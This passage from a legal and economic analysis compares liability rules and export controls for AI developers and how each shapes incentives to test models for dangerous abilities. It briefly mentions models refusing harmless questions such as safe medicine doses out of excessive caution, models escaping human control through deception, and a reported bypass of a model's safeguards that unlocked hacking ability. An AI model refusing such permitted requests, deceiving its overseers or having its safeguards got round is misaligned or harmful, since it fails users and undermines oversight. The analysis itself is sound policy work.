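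Weil's claim that liability would slow only harmful products is therefore strongest when the people who benefit are paying customers, and weaker when a model finds a flaw in free software that millions of people use. Ramakrishnan also expects developers to make their models too cautious, for example by having them refuse to discuss safe doses of a common medicine in case someone misuses the answer. A similar problem probably affected vaccines, whose manufacturers faced so much liability that Congress had to protect them.

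In response, Weil proposes subsidising work that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because a well-funded developer would still save money by having its model refuse a risky request. The government would have to pay for particular abilities in particular circumstances, which would be very hard to administer. This objection is strongest against strict liability for every misuse of a model and weaker against the Institute's bill, which would leave a developer's liability for small harms unchanged.

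Deciding which abilities are abnormally dangerous is also difficult. Planning an attack on a power grid might qualify, but Ramakrishnan asks how courts should treat the ability to find flaws in complicated code, or in simple code. These skills differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to do and what could justify releasing them, and a negligence court already weighs both. The Institute's bill avoids the problem by using the size of the harm instead of the type of ability. But its threshold for computing operations may quickly become outdated if better training methods let smaller models acquire the same skills.

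Case law does not favour Weil either. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In 1985, for example, the Oregon Supreme Court refused to apply it to a gun maker. Many courts also exclude activities that are in common usage, and developing powerful models may become common as more companies learn how. Ramakrishnan accepts that legislatures could override both obstacles, so proposing a statute, as the Institute does, is more realistic than waiting for judges.

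### When a disaster would bankrupt the developer

Strict liability is meant to make a developer treat other people's losses as its own, but it cannot do that for losses larger than the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion.

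Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would cost it everything it owns. Under negligence, a jury might decide that a developer that chose the safer release had taken reasonable care. Suppose the developer is worth $800 billion, and the chance that a jury would hold it liable after a disaster is 50% if it chose the safer release and 90% if it chose the other. Its expected losses are then

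0.01 × 0.5 × $800 billion = $4 billion for the safer release, and

0.01 × 0.9 × $800 billion = $7.2 billion for the more dangerous one.

The developer would choose the safer release unless the other earned at least $3.2 billion more.

The argument is weaker when precautions reduce the *probability* of a disaster, because even a company that might go bankrupt wants to avoid bankruptcy. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion can choose among safety programmes that reduce the risk of a $200 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, 0.5% or 0.1%. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the developer's expected liability. The negligence column assumes that a court would accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care.

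| Safety programme | Risk of disaster | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

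A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence. Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, which neither rule produces. If the court required the comprehensive programme as reasonable care, the developer would go back to the basic one, since paying $200 million to avoid a 1% chance of losing $5 billion is not worthwhile. Negligence therefore has an advantage here only if the developer would find the court's standard worth meeting.

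Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing may save the company after a disaster. Under strict liability, they can no longer make that argument.

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it, so he wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses. His example is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial. The harm is limited, but the incident is evidence that a similar system could do something far worse. The break-in at Hugging Face might also count as a near miss.

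How well damages awards for near misses make developers take account of catastrophic losses depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion for any one incident. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, awards of up to $10 billion each could make developers take account of a $10 trillion loss. If there are only ten, the limit is $100 billion. If a model behaved well until it could do great damage, there would be no near misses beforehand.

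The U.S. Constitution may also limit such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it had upheld a $10 million award although actual damages were only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. *TXO* supports Weil's argument, but the defendant in that case had acted in bad faith. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, so a developer that truly did not expect its model's capabilities would have a strong argument against paying them, unless a legislature changed the rule.

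## Export controls on dual-use technology

A court can make a developer pay only after someone has suffered harm, and a large enough disaster would leave the developer unable to pay. Export controls apply earlier, because a government can refuse a licence and stop a company from sending a product abroad before anyone has misused it. Many of these controls cover *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or missiles.

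In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces dual-use controls under the Export Administration Regulations. Weapons and other defence items fall under separate State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Exports include transfers of information as well as shipments of goods. An engineer who emails a controlled drawing to Shanghai has exported it. Handing the drawing to a visiting Chinese colleague in California also counts as an export, which lawyers call a *deemed export*.

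The Commerce Control List describes dual-use items mostly by what they can do. For example, one entry covers certain accelerometers that work at more than 100 times the force of gravity. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends largely on its destination, and the item remains listed even if the exporter underestimates its performance. End-use rules can also cover an unlisted item, even an ordinary pump, if the exporter knows that the customer wants it for a purpose such as making chemical weapons.

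### "Specially designed"

Describing items by performance works for accelerometers but not for everything, since a bolt from a fighter jet may also fit a tractor. Many entries therefore cover items "specially designed" for some function or product. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to keep the current definition, in effect since October 2013, from depending on the designer's purpose, although the phrase suggests that it does. In its proposal for the definition, *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), the Bureau said one aim was a test that did not require anyone to "divine the intentions of the original designer".

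The definition of "specially designed" in section 772.1 of the regulations starts with a broad "catch" and then "releases" some of the items caught. Paragraph (a)(1) catches an item if, as a result of development, it has any property "peculiarly responsible for" a level of performance, a characteristic or a function that a list entry describes. Development covers every stage before serial production, from design research to the testing of prototypes. Paragraph (a)(2) catches parts, accessories and software for use in or with a listed product.

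The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, an online guide for exporters, illustrates paragraph (a)(1) with a garage door opener. One list entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends an encoded signal that someone could use to set off a bomb, but it is not specially designed for that because it has a short range and simple encoding. A transmitter with a longer range, advanced encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would be specially designed.

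The releases apply to parts, accessories and software, but not to complete machines. Three of the six depend on what the people developing the item knew at the time.

| Release | What the exporter must show about development |
|---|---|
| (b)(4) | The developers knew that the item was for use in both controlled products and ordinary ones |
| (b)(5) | The developers made the item for general use, without knowledge that it was for a particular product or type of product |
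| (b)(6) | The developers knew that the item was for uncontrolled products only, or for a mixture of uncontrolled and very lightly controlled ones |

The exporter must prove this with documents from the development period, such as design papers, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Without them, the item stays specially designed. Later events don't affect these three releases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain that neither the item's first use nor its main market is relevant.

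Another release, (b)(3), does not depend on an item's design history. The 2012 proposal gives the example of a radiator designed in the 1980s for large military transport vehicles. By 2010 it had become cheap enough for a manufacturer to put it in an ordinary fire truck, and that use could release it regardless of what its designers intended.

### A general model that can write intrusion software

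Suppose an American company with customers around the world releases a general model trained to write and repair code. Outsiders then find that it can also write programs that evade a computer's protections and take control of it. The most relevant list entry is 4D004, which, according to Base's *ECCN 4D004*, an unofficial copy, covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". The regulations define intrusion software, roughly, as software made to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections in order to take or change data or run an outsider's instructions.

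The entry covers only software, so the company might argue that a model is a set of numbers, not software. That argument is weak for a complete model, because the Bureau described AI models as software programs in a 2025 rule. The company could also argue that the entry is aimed at the kits spyware vendors use to build and run their products. But the entry covers software for generating intrusion software, and a model that writes an attack program generates it in the ordinary sense of the word.

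Paragraph (a)(1) is harder to apply. The hacking skill came from training, and training is surely part of development, so the skill is "a result of development" even though nobody wanted it. But according to the 2012 proposal, being capable of a use is not enough unless "someone did something during the item's development so that it would achieve" the listed function. "So that" can mean "with the result that", in which case the paragraph can cover a company surprised by its model's skill, or "in order that", in which case it covers only a company that trained its model to attack.

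The first reading fits better because the definition uses causal language and the Bureau said it did not want exporters and juries to investigate anyone's intentions. The main limit is then the phrase "peculiarly responsible", which the decision tool describes as requiring a "direct and proximate causal relationship" that is central or special to the function. A model needs mostly the same skills to write attacks as to repair software, so the company can argue that such a model is like the garage door opener. The government can reply that, under the Bureau's explanation, properties may be peculiarly responsible for a function even if uncontrolled products share them.

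The company should win this argument if the model is only mediocre at writing attacks. Its case is harder if the model reliably defeats modern protections, and very weak if the company trained the model further on attacks. That training would also bring the model under the words "or modified" in the entry, as it would if a stranger did the same to a published model.

Even if paragraph (a) covers the model, one of the releases may exclude it. The Bureau wrote the releases mainly for parts that go into machines, and they are awkward to apply to a model. The closest fit is (b)(5), for general-purpose items. A company whose training and marketing plans describe a general assistant would have a good claim to it. A forecast that the model would also be good at hacking would weaken the claim, but perhaps not defeat it, since a company can know that a model will be able to hack without knowing that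 it is *for* hacking. A company that kept no records of its plans could not use the release at all, even if it truly did not expect the capability.

The company could ask the government for a formal decision. It could also argue that the model meets the written definition of "specially designed" but should not be treated that way. The Commerce, Defense and State Departments would all have to agree. Commerce does not seem to regard 4D004 as an obvious fit, since it relied on other powers when it acted against two general models over their hacking capabilities in June 2026.

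### "Required" technology

The list also covers *technology*, meaning information for developing, producing or using listed items, but only where it is "required". Information is "required" only if it is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. In the regulations' example, a product needs a licence if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. Methods A, B and C together can make a product that reaches 399 megahertz. If a manufacturer also needs methods D and E to reach 400, only D and E are "required", and this control does not apply to A, B and C.

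The Bureau took paragraph (a)(1) from the definition of "required", but that definition does not refer to development and has no releases that depend on what anyone knew. Another list entry covers technology for developing intrusion software, with exceptions for disclosing flaws so that others can repair them and for responding to attacks. If a model tells a user abroad how to get a spy program past a phone's defences, and includes the crucial step, its explanation may be controlled technology whether or not the developer planned for the model to know it.

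Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export controls already apply to companies that host their own models, "whether or not they intended their models to have such capabilities". The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, worked with an expert on the State Department's rules to test models from four leading American developers. Each model answered straightforward questions with information that those rules would probably control in at least one category of defence items. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so some of the information may have been wrong.

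A developer cannot easily filter out controlled information. Deciding whether a document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Much of what a model writes repeats public information, which the controls generally exclude. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending those instructions to one user does not count as publication.

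### What an exporter "knows"

The end-use rules and the three releases in the table use the same definition of knowledge. Knowledge of a circumstance includes certainty, but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The government can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts".

The export regulations define knowledge more broadly than the Model Penal Code, under which awareness of a high probability amounts to knowledge only of existing facts. Under the regulations, a developer that thinks a customer will very probably use its model to design a missile next year already knows of that use. The definition is also easier for the government to satisfy than the test in *Global-Tech*, which requires both a belief in a high probability and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The regulations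 treat avoidance as evidence of awareness, not as a separate requirement. The definition is still not a negligence standard, because the regulations list "reason to know" as a variant of "knowledge". The phrase therefore does not seem to cover someone who was merely careless, though it can under the wiretap statute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its official "know your customer" guidance, tells exporters to look for "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. An exporter that sees a red flag must investigate, but otherwise it may generally take the customer's word. The guidance also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing salespeople to tell customers not to mention what they want the product for. A policy of avoiding bad information does not protect a company and usually makes the penalty worse.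 An employee's knowledge can count as the company's, and a company without procedures for passing such knowledge to senior officials may also be self-blinding.

For an AI developer, the guidance is clearest about customers. A manager who tells the abuse team to stop reading reports about a suspicious account is self-blinding. Deciding not to test the model for hacking skill is different, because the guidance covers information that reaches a company in the normal course of business, and test results don't exist until the company runs the test. A manager who cancels a test after five alarming attempts comes closer to self-blinding, because the company already has some of the results.

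Following the guidance does not guarantee protection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) proposed adding a safe harbour linked to the red flags and removing a sentence stating that the guidance "does not change or interpret" the regulations, but the guidance still contains that sentence.

### Penalties with and without fault

The government does not have to prove any mental state to impose a civil penalty for exporting a listed item without a required licence. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted strict liability for civil export violations in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). The maximum penalty is more than $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher, and the Bureau can also ban a company from exporting. Just Security's article on model outputs adds that a developer would not automatically escape liability because a user had tricked its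 model into answering. If each answer counted as an export, the developer of a popular model could commit many violations in a day.

Violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 are crimes only if they are willful, and are then punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Courts generally take "willful" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which rule it broke, which is a higher standard than most crimes require.

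Suppose the government decides that 4D004 covers the general model that writes intrusion software, and the company sold access to a customer in a country for which a licence was required before anyone on its staff suspected the model had this skill. The company could owe a civil penalty, but it committed no crime. If its testers had found the skill and its lawyers had told executives that a licence was necessary, selling anyway would probably be a crime.

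If a model is on no control list, an end-use rule normally applies only if the exporter knew of the forbidden use, even in a civil case. A careless developer can therefore escape liability under these rules because it never thought about its customers. An unplanned capability can still make a careful developer liable without fault if it brings the model under a control list.

### The European rules

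The European Union's dual-use list has the same entry for tools that generate intrusion software. For items outside the list, Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821 applies to three groups of uses: chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them; military uses in countries under an arms embargo; and parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter's duties depend on how much it knows about the intended use.

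| The exporter's position | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The authorities have informed it that the item is or may be intended for such a use | It needs a licence |
| It is aware that the item is intended for such a use | It must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence |
| It has grounds for suspecting such a use | It needs a licence only if its country's own law requires one |

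The EU term "aware" is probably narrower than "knowledge" in the American regulations. In its 2024 guidelines on a related rule about surveillance tools, the European Commission treated awareness as positive knowledge and said that a possibility of misuse was not enough, although exporters must take steps to inform themselves. "Grounds for suspecting" is a lower standard, closer to negligence, but it applies only in countries that have chosen to use it.

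All three positions concern what someone intends to do with the item. If a developer discovers that its model can help design a pathogen, Article 4 does not require it to tell anyone unless it also learns something about a customer. If the customer is a criminal who wants to shut down a hospital for ransom, that use falls outside Article 4's three groups.

### Controls on the models themselves

The first American definition of a dangerous general model was based on what the model can do. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass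 destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still met the definition.

Executive Order 14110's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" did not depend on whether the developer wanted the ability, and the phrase "could be easily modified" extended it to abilities that would appear only after further training. But a company cannot tell whether its model meets such a definition until it has tested the model. The order required companies to report to the government on models that might qualify. Until officials set better criteria, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It was a reporting duty, not an export control, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

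Days before that, the outgoing administration had published an export control on models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a list entry, 4E091, for the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced closed models, and required a licence to send them to any destination. The Bureau was worried about weapons and cyberattacks, but it did not define the control by a model's ability to help with either. It chose chips and weights because developers need large clusters of chips to train the strongest models, and a model's weights are much harder to reproduce than its basic design. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the control left out closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and all open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

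Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion rule. Two days before the May 15, 2025 deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. The Bureau formally rescinded it eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The new rule returns to a mental state standard. Among other things, it requires a licence to export advanced AI chips if the exporter has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

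### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, after the rescission was announced but before it was formally complete, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the company's newest and most powerful models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking ability.

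The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic described it as narrow, and said the flaws it revealed were minor and other public models could find them too.

An "is informed" letter removes most of the dispute over mental states, because an exporter cannot plead ignorance of a danger the government has told it about. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never one as broad as this directive. The method works only for a danger that somebody has already found.

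Commerce's legal grounds were shaky. It relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That rule is hard to apply to a customer in Canada. Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, but Mayer Brown points out that the Bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

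Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for treating access as an export, which is that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on thousands of its answers. The essay responds that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good, but it is weaker if copying a model through its answers is much cheaper than reconstructing source code.

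Commerce backed down before any court had settled the question. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it dropped the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

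### What the rules cover now

With entry 4E091 gone, no list entry covers a model's weights as such. An American company that sends weights abroad still has to consider the end-use rules, another letter from Commerce, and entries such as 4D004 that might cover a particular model. According to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay, giving the weights to a foreign employee probably counts as releasing technology.

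Under the Bureau's old advice, export controls still appear not to cover access to a model that stays on the company's servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the Bureau does not yet have that power.

A model's individual answers do leave the server, and Rozenshtein accepts that some of them arguably count as technology. The statute covers information "necessary" for a listed item, while the regulations use the narrower word "required". A programming textbook may be necessary for writing a spy program, but it is not "required" because it is not peculiarly responsible for one. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce's letter identified no listed item for which the two models were necessary or required.

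Published models are the largest gap in these controls. The regulations exclude technology and software that a company makes public without restricting redistribution. If a developer publishes its weights on those terms, the dual-use controls generally no longer cover them, even if the developer knows that the model can write attacks. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so the government would have to act at some other point, such as before publication.

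### Counting operations instead of reading minds

A control like 4E091 avoids nearly all the difficulties that "specially designed" raises. A developer knows, or can work out from its records, roughly how many operations it used to train a model. Nobody has to determine what the developer wanted, expected or suspected, and skipping a test does not change whether the control applies. This is presumably why several AI safety statutes and bills use similar compute thresholds.

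Mental state still matters in some cases. Prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, and a cloud company that rented out chips would be responsible for a customer's export of weights only if it had aided the violation. The 2025 rule therefore directed such companies to ask foreign customers whether they meant to export the models they were training.

The greater weakness is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro presumably took similar amounts of computing, yet the one trained without security material was worse at hacking. Better prompts and tools can make a model more dangerous without adding to the computing total, and a little further training on attacks adds almost nothing to it. A small specialised model may also be more dangerous in one field than a large general one, which is why the 2023 order set a much lower threshold for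 models trained on biological data.

A threshold can also cover a harmless model. That may be acceptable for a licensing rule, since the company can apply for a licence, but the threshold would be much harder to justify as the basis for a penalty after a disaster. If a model below the threshold helped someone build a weapon, its developer would have complied with 4E091 even if its own testers had already reported the ability.

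## How each standard changes the incentive to test

A compute threshold covers a model whether or not its developer tests it for dangerous abilities. Under most other standards, liability depends partly on what the developer knew, suspected or should have found out, so a test can change how much the developer later owes. The results may show that the company was careful, or that it knew of a danger and released the model anyway. Economists and lawyers studied how liability affects the incentive to test for decades before general-purpose models existed, mostly in connection with chemicals, medicines and crimes by employees.

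### Shavell on learning about risk

The economist Steven Shavell gives the basic analysis in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). It concerns people whose activity may be safe or dangerous, and who can pay to find out which before deciding how careful to be. For example, a landlord with twenty old houses could pay for a survey and then rewire only the houses that need it, instead of all of them or none.

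Under strict liability, the landlord pays for every fire that faulty wiring causes, whether or not he ordered a survey. So he has a reason to order one whenever it would save more in fires and needless rewiring than it costs, which is also when society would want him to. Shavell concluded that strict liability gives people the right incentive both to learn about a risk and to guard against it.

Negligence can also discourage a landlord from ordering a survey, depending on how a court treats one who never looked. If the court asks whether a reasonable landlord would have ordered a survey, skipping it is itself negligent. If the court asks only whether he was careful enough given what he actually knew, he is not liable as long as he knows nothing. A survey could only give him new duties, so he is better off without one. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*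 (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) likewise summarises Shavell as concluding that the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule.

Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in a companion article that negligence can lead to too much investigation. Someone who meets the standard of care is not liable for accidents that still happen, so learning what the standard requires may be worth more to that person than to society. For model abilities that could help someone start an epidemic, too little testing is the more serious worry.

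### One model under five rules

An example with invented figures shows how far the rules differ. A developer is about to release a model, and the facts are as follows:

- There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability.
- If it does, the expected harm is $500 million without safeguards and $50 million with them.
- The safeguards cost $40 million.
- A test that is always right costs $2 million.

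Suppose also that the developer cares only about money and can pay any damages, that courts make no mistakes, and that victims can always prove which model harmed them.

A developer that tests pays $2 million for the test and has a 10% chance of needing $40 million in safeguards, for an average total of $6 million. A developer that releases the model untested spends nothing in advance but exposes other people to a 10% chance of $500 million in harm, an average of $50 million. The table shows each choice's average cost to the developer, including damages.

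| Rule | Without a test | With a test |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for abilities the developer actually knew of | $0 | $6 million |
| Recklessness, if the developer was unaware of the 10% chance | $0 | $6 million |
| Recklessness, if the developer was aware of it | $50 million | $6 million |
| Negligence, with a duty to test | $50 million | $6 million |
| Strict liability | $50 million | $11 million |

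A developer that tests pays $5 million more under strict liability than under negligence because it must also pay for the harm that happens despite its safeguards. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss. The two strict liability figures also equal the total costs to society, which is why Shavell's landlord makes the right choice under that rule.

The actual-knowledge rule leads to the most harm. The developer saves $6 million by staying ignorant, while the expected harm to everyone else rises from $5 million to $50 million. The doctrine of willful blindness does not apply here, because nobody at the company thinks the model is highly likely to have the ability. If the chance that it did were 90% and managers cancelled the test to avoid confirming it, the doctrine would apply, and the average cost of not testing would rise to $450 million.

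Under a recklessness standard, a developer that has noticed the 10% chance has a strong reason to test, because testing saves it $44 million. This assumes a court would call the risk substantial and unjustified, which seems likely when a $2 million test could have dealt with it. But a developer that has not noticed the chance owes nothing, so a company may be tempted to avoid forecasting as well as testing. A leading developer would find that difficult, because it has to forecast a model's capabilities to decide whether to train it, and its published safety framework probably lists the danger already.

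A developer could also skip the test and add safeguards to every model. Under strict liability, this would cost $45 million on average, much more than testing but slightly less than doing nothing. Strict liability can therefore encourage precautions even against an ability that no one yet knows how to test for.

### When test records help the victims

Victims often cannot prove which model harmed them. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011), Shavell notes that liability deters less to the extent that injurers might escape suit. This weakens a developer's incentive to test even more, because the test itself may make escape less likely. Ramakrishnan points out that records of a company's diligence also give plaintiffs' lawyers evidence of causation and of the company's awareness of the risk.

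Suppose victims can trace the harm to the developer 15% of the time if it has no test records and 80% of the time if it has them. These figures are invented too. Under strict liability, the developer's average costs become

0.15 × $50 million = $7.5 million without a test, and

$2 million + 0.1 × ($40 million + 0.8 × $50 million) = $10 million with one.

The developer now saves $2.5 million by not testing. Testing and adding safeguards still costs $6 million on average, but it reduces the developer's expected damages by only $3.5 million, from $7.5 million to $4 million. Society's costs have not changed, so not testing still leaves society as a whole $39 million worse off.

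Under negligence with a duty to test, the untested developer again expects to pay $7.5 million. The tested developer pays only the original $6 million, because it was careful and owes nothing even when victims trace the harm to it. Testing is therefore still cheaper, but only by $1.5 million. It would become the more expensive choice if victims could trace less than 12% of the harm without test records. Under strict liability, that threshold is 20%.

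The gap between 15% and 80% may exaggerate the value of test records. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack has to show that the model was capable of the attack and that the attacker used it. Capability tests help show the first, but if the developer has kept that version of the model, experts can test it after the attack. Showing the second depends more on user logs, and a developer that fears lawsuits has a similar reason to keep fewer of them.

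A developer that publishes its parameters has no logs of outside use. Ramakrishnan argues that the need to prove causation therefore rewards the riskier form of release. He thinks negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a jury may decide that publishing the parameters was itself careless. That is true when a case reaches a jury, but the developer's advantage comes from cases that never get that far because causation can't be proved.

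Courts have sometimes let victims recover without identifying the company that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over DES, a drug doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. She blamed her tumour on her mother's use of the drug but could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed such plaintiffs to recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. If a developer with a 30% share had to pay 30% of the harm in the example, strict liability would cost it $15 million without a test and $7.5 million with one. But a court would have trouble deciding which models belonged in the market, because models differ greatly in what they can do, whereas every company made DES to the same formula. Many courts have also refused to extend *Sindell* to other products.

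### Why higher damages may not help

In 1994, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described a similar problem with corporate crime. A company that monitors its employees prevents some crimes for which it could be convicted, but it also uncovers others, and the evidence may reach prosecutors. Arlen argued that if the second effect is large enough, a higher fine can lead a company to monitor less, and employees may then commit more crimes.

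The same can happen with tests. In the example, testing makes the harm about five times easier to trace, but the safeguards cut the expected harm to a tenth, so testing lowers the developer's expected damages. If the safeguards left $100 million of expected harm instead of $50 million, testing would raise the developer's expected damages under strict liability from $7.5 million to $8 million, even before counting its other costs. Doubling every award would then double that increase, from $500,000 to $1 million. Whether higher damages encourage testing therefore depends on how well safeguards work. Their effectiveness is uncertain for hacking skill, most of which survived Moonshot's attempt to keep it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

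#### Punitive damages

Punitive damages usually require at least recklessness, and a report in which the company's own testers describe the danger is strong evidence that the company knew of it, even if managers responded. Ramakrishnan adds that such evidence can lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Switching to strict liability would therefore only partly solve the problem, because a jury that sees the report may still award more than one that doesn't.

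Suppose the developer in the negligence case tests its model and adds safeguards, but there is a 20% chance that a jury will wrongly call the safeguards inadequate. With harm traced 80% of the time, the possibility of error adds

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 × $50 million = $0.8 million

to the developer's average cost, for a total of $6.8 million. Testing still beats the $7.5 million cost of not testing. But if a jury that makes this mistake also reads the test report and awards punitive damages of twice the compensation, the error adds $2.4 million instead. The total is then $8.4 million, and the developer is better off not testing.

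The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes liability. If victims can trace harm only 15% of the time, a court should multiply compensation by about 6.7, and if they can trace it 80% of the time, by 1.25. Under strict liability, this would restore the original costs of $50 million without a test and $11 million with one. Courts look for recklessness instead, so they tend to punish a developer that kept records more than one that has none. A developer that didn't test could also face punitive damages for ignoring a risk it had recognised, but its victims would have less evidence to show the jury.

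Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan sees a serious drawback, since compensation alone can give companies too little reason to be careful. He suggests they might instead impose extra damages on a developer that failed to hire competent, independent evaluators to look for the kind of harm that occurred. In the strict liability example, adding a third to compensation would be enough to make testing worthwhile. But he doubts that any such change could fully offset the problem, and concludes that any form of compensatory liability will tend to discourage inquiry.

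A developer that faced no liability would not test in this example either, because it would pay $2 million for a test and get nothing in return. Ramakrishnan's conclusion is therefore easy to overstate. Strict liability with imperfect tracing makes testing only slightly less attractive, increasing the loss to $2.5 million. Only the actual-knowledge rule makes testing much less attractive, increasing the loss to $6 million. Negligence with a duty to test still rewards testing unless tracing is very unlikely or juries make too many costly mistakes.

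### When ignorance is believable

Laws that require companies to disclose what they know can also discourage testing, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in a 1985 article about a seller who can test a product's quality before selling it. Without a disclosure law, buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller ran no test or is hiding a bad result. Sellers with good results publish them, so buyers become suspicious of silent sellers, and a seller has to test to escape suspicion. If the law requires sellers to publish every result, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller ran no test, so a seller can skip testing without arousing suspicion.

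By the same logic, a law that made AI developers publish any test results on biological weapons could reward a developer for not testing. Requiring tests as well as disclosure would remove that reward. But the first half of the argument, that developers face pressure to test voluntarily, holds only if buyers care about the result. A company choosing a model to answer customer emails has little reason to ask whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

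Insurance can make ignorance attractive in another way. Bajtelsmit and Thistle analyse a company that dislikes financial risk and can insure against lawsuits. They find that the company may prefer not to know how dangerous its activity is, even when the information is free. If it learned that the activity was dangerous, it would have to pay more for precautions or insurance. A company that remains ignorant can avoid that risk by buying insurance at an average price.

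In the negligence example with imperfect tracing, a developer that doesn't test could insure against all its liability for about $7.5 million. A developer that tests has a 90% chance of paying $2 million and a 10% chance of paying $42 million. Testing is cheaper on average, but a start-up that could not survive a $42 million bill might skip testing and pay the predictable premium. That risk would matter little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

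Bajtelsmit and Thistle also report from their earlier work that the attraction of ignorance depends on whether insurers can tell if a customer has investigated. If they cannot, information is always worth having in the model. Like the suspicious buyers in Matthews and Postlewaite's argument, these insurers have to allow for customers who know they are dangerous and keep quiet about it.

### Evidence from chemicals and cigarettes

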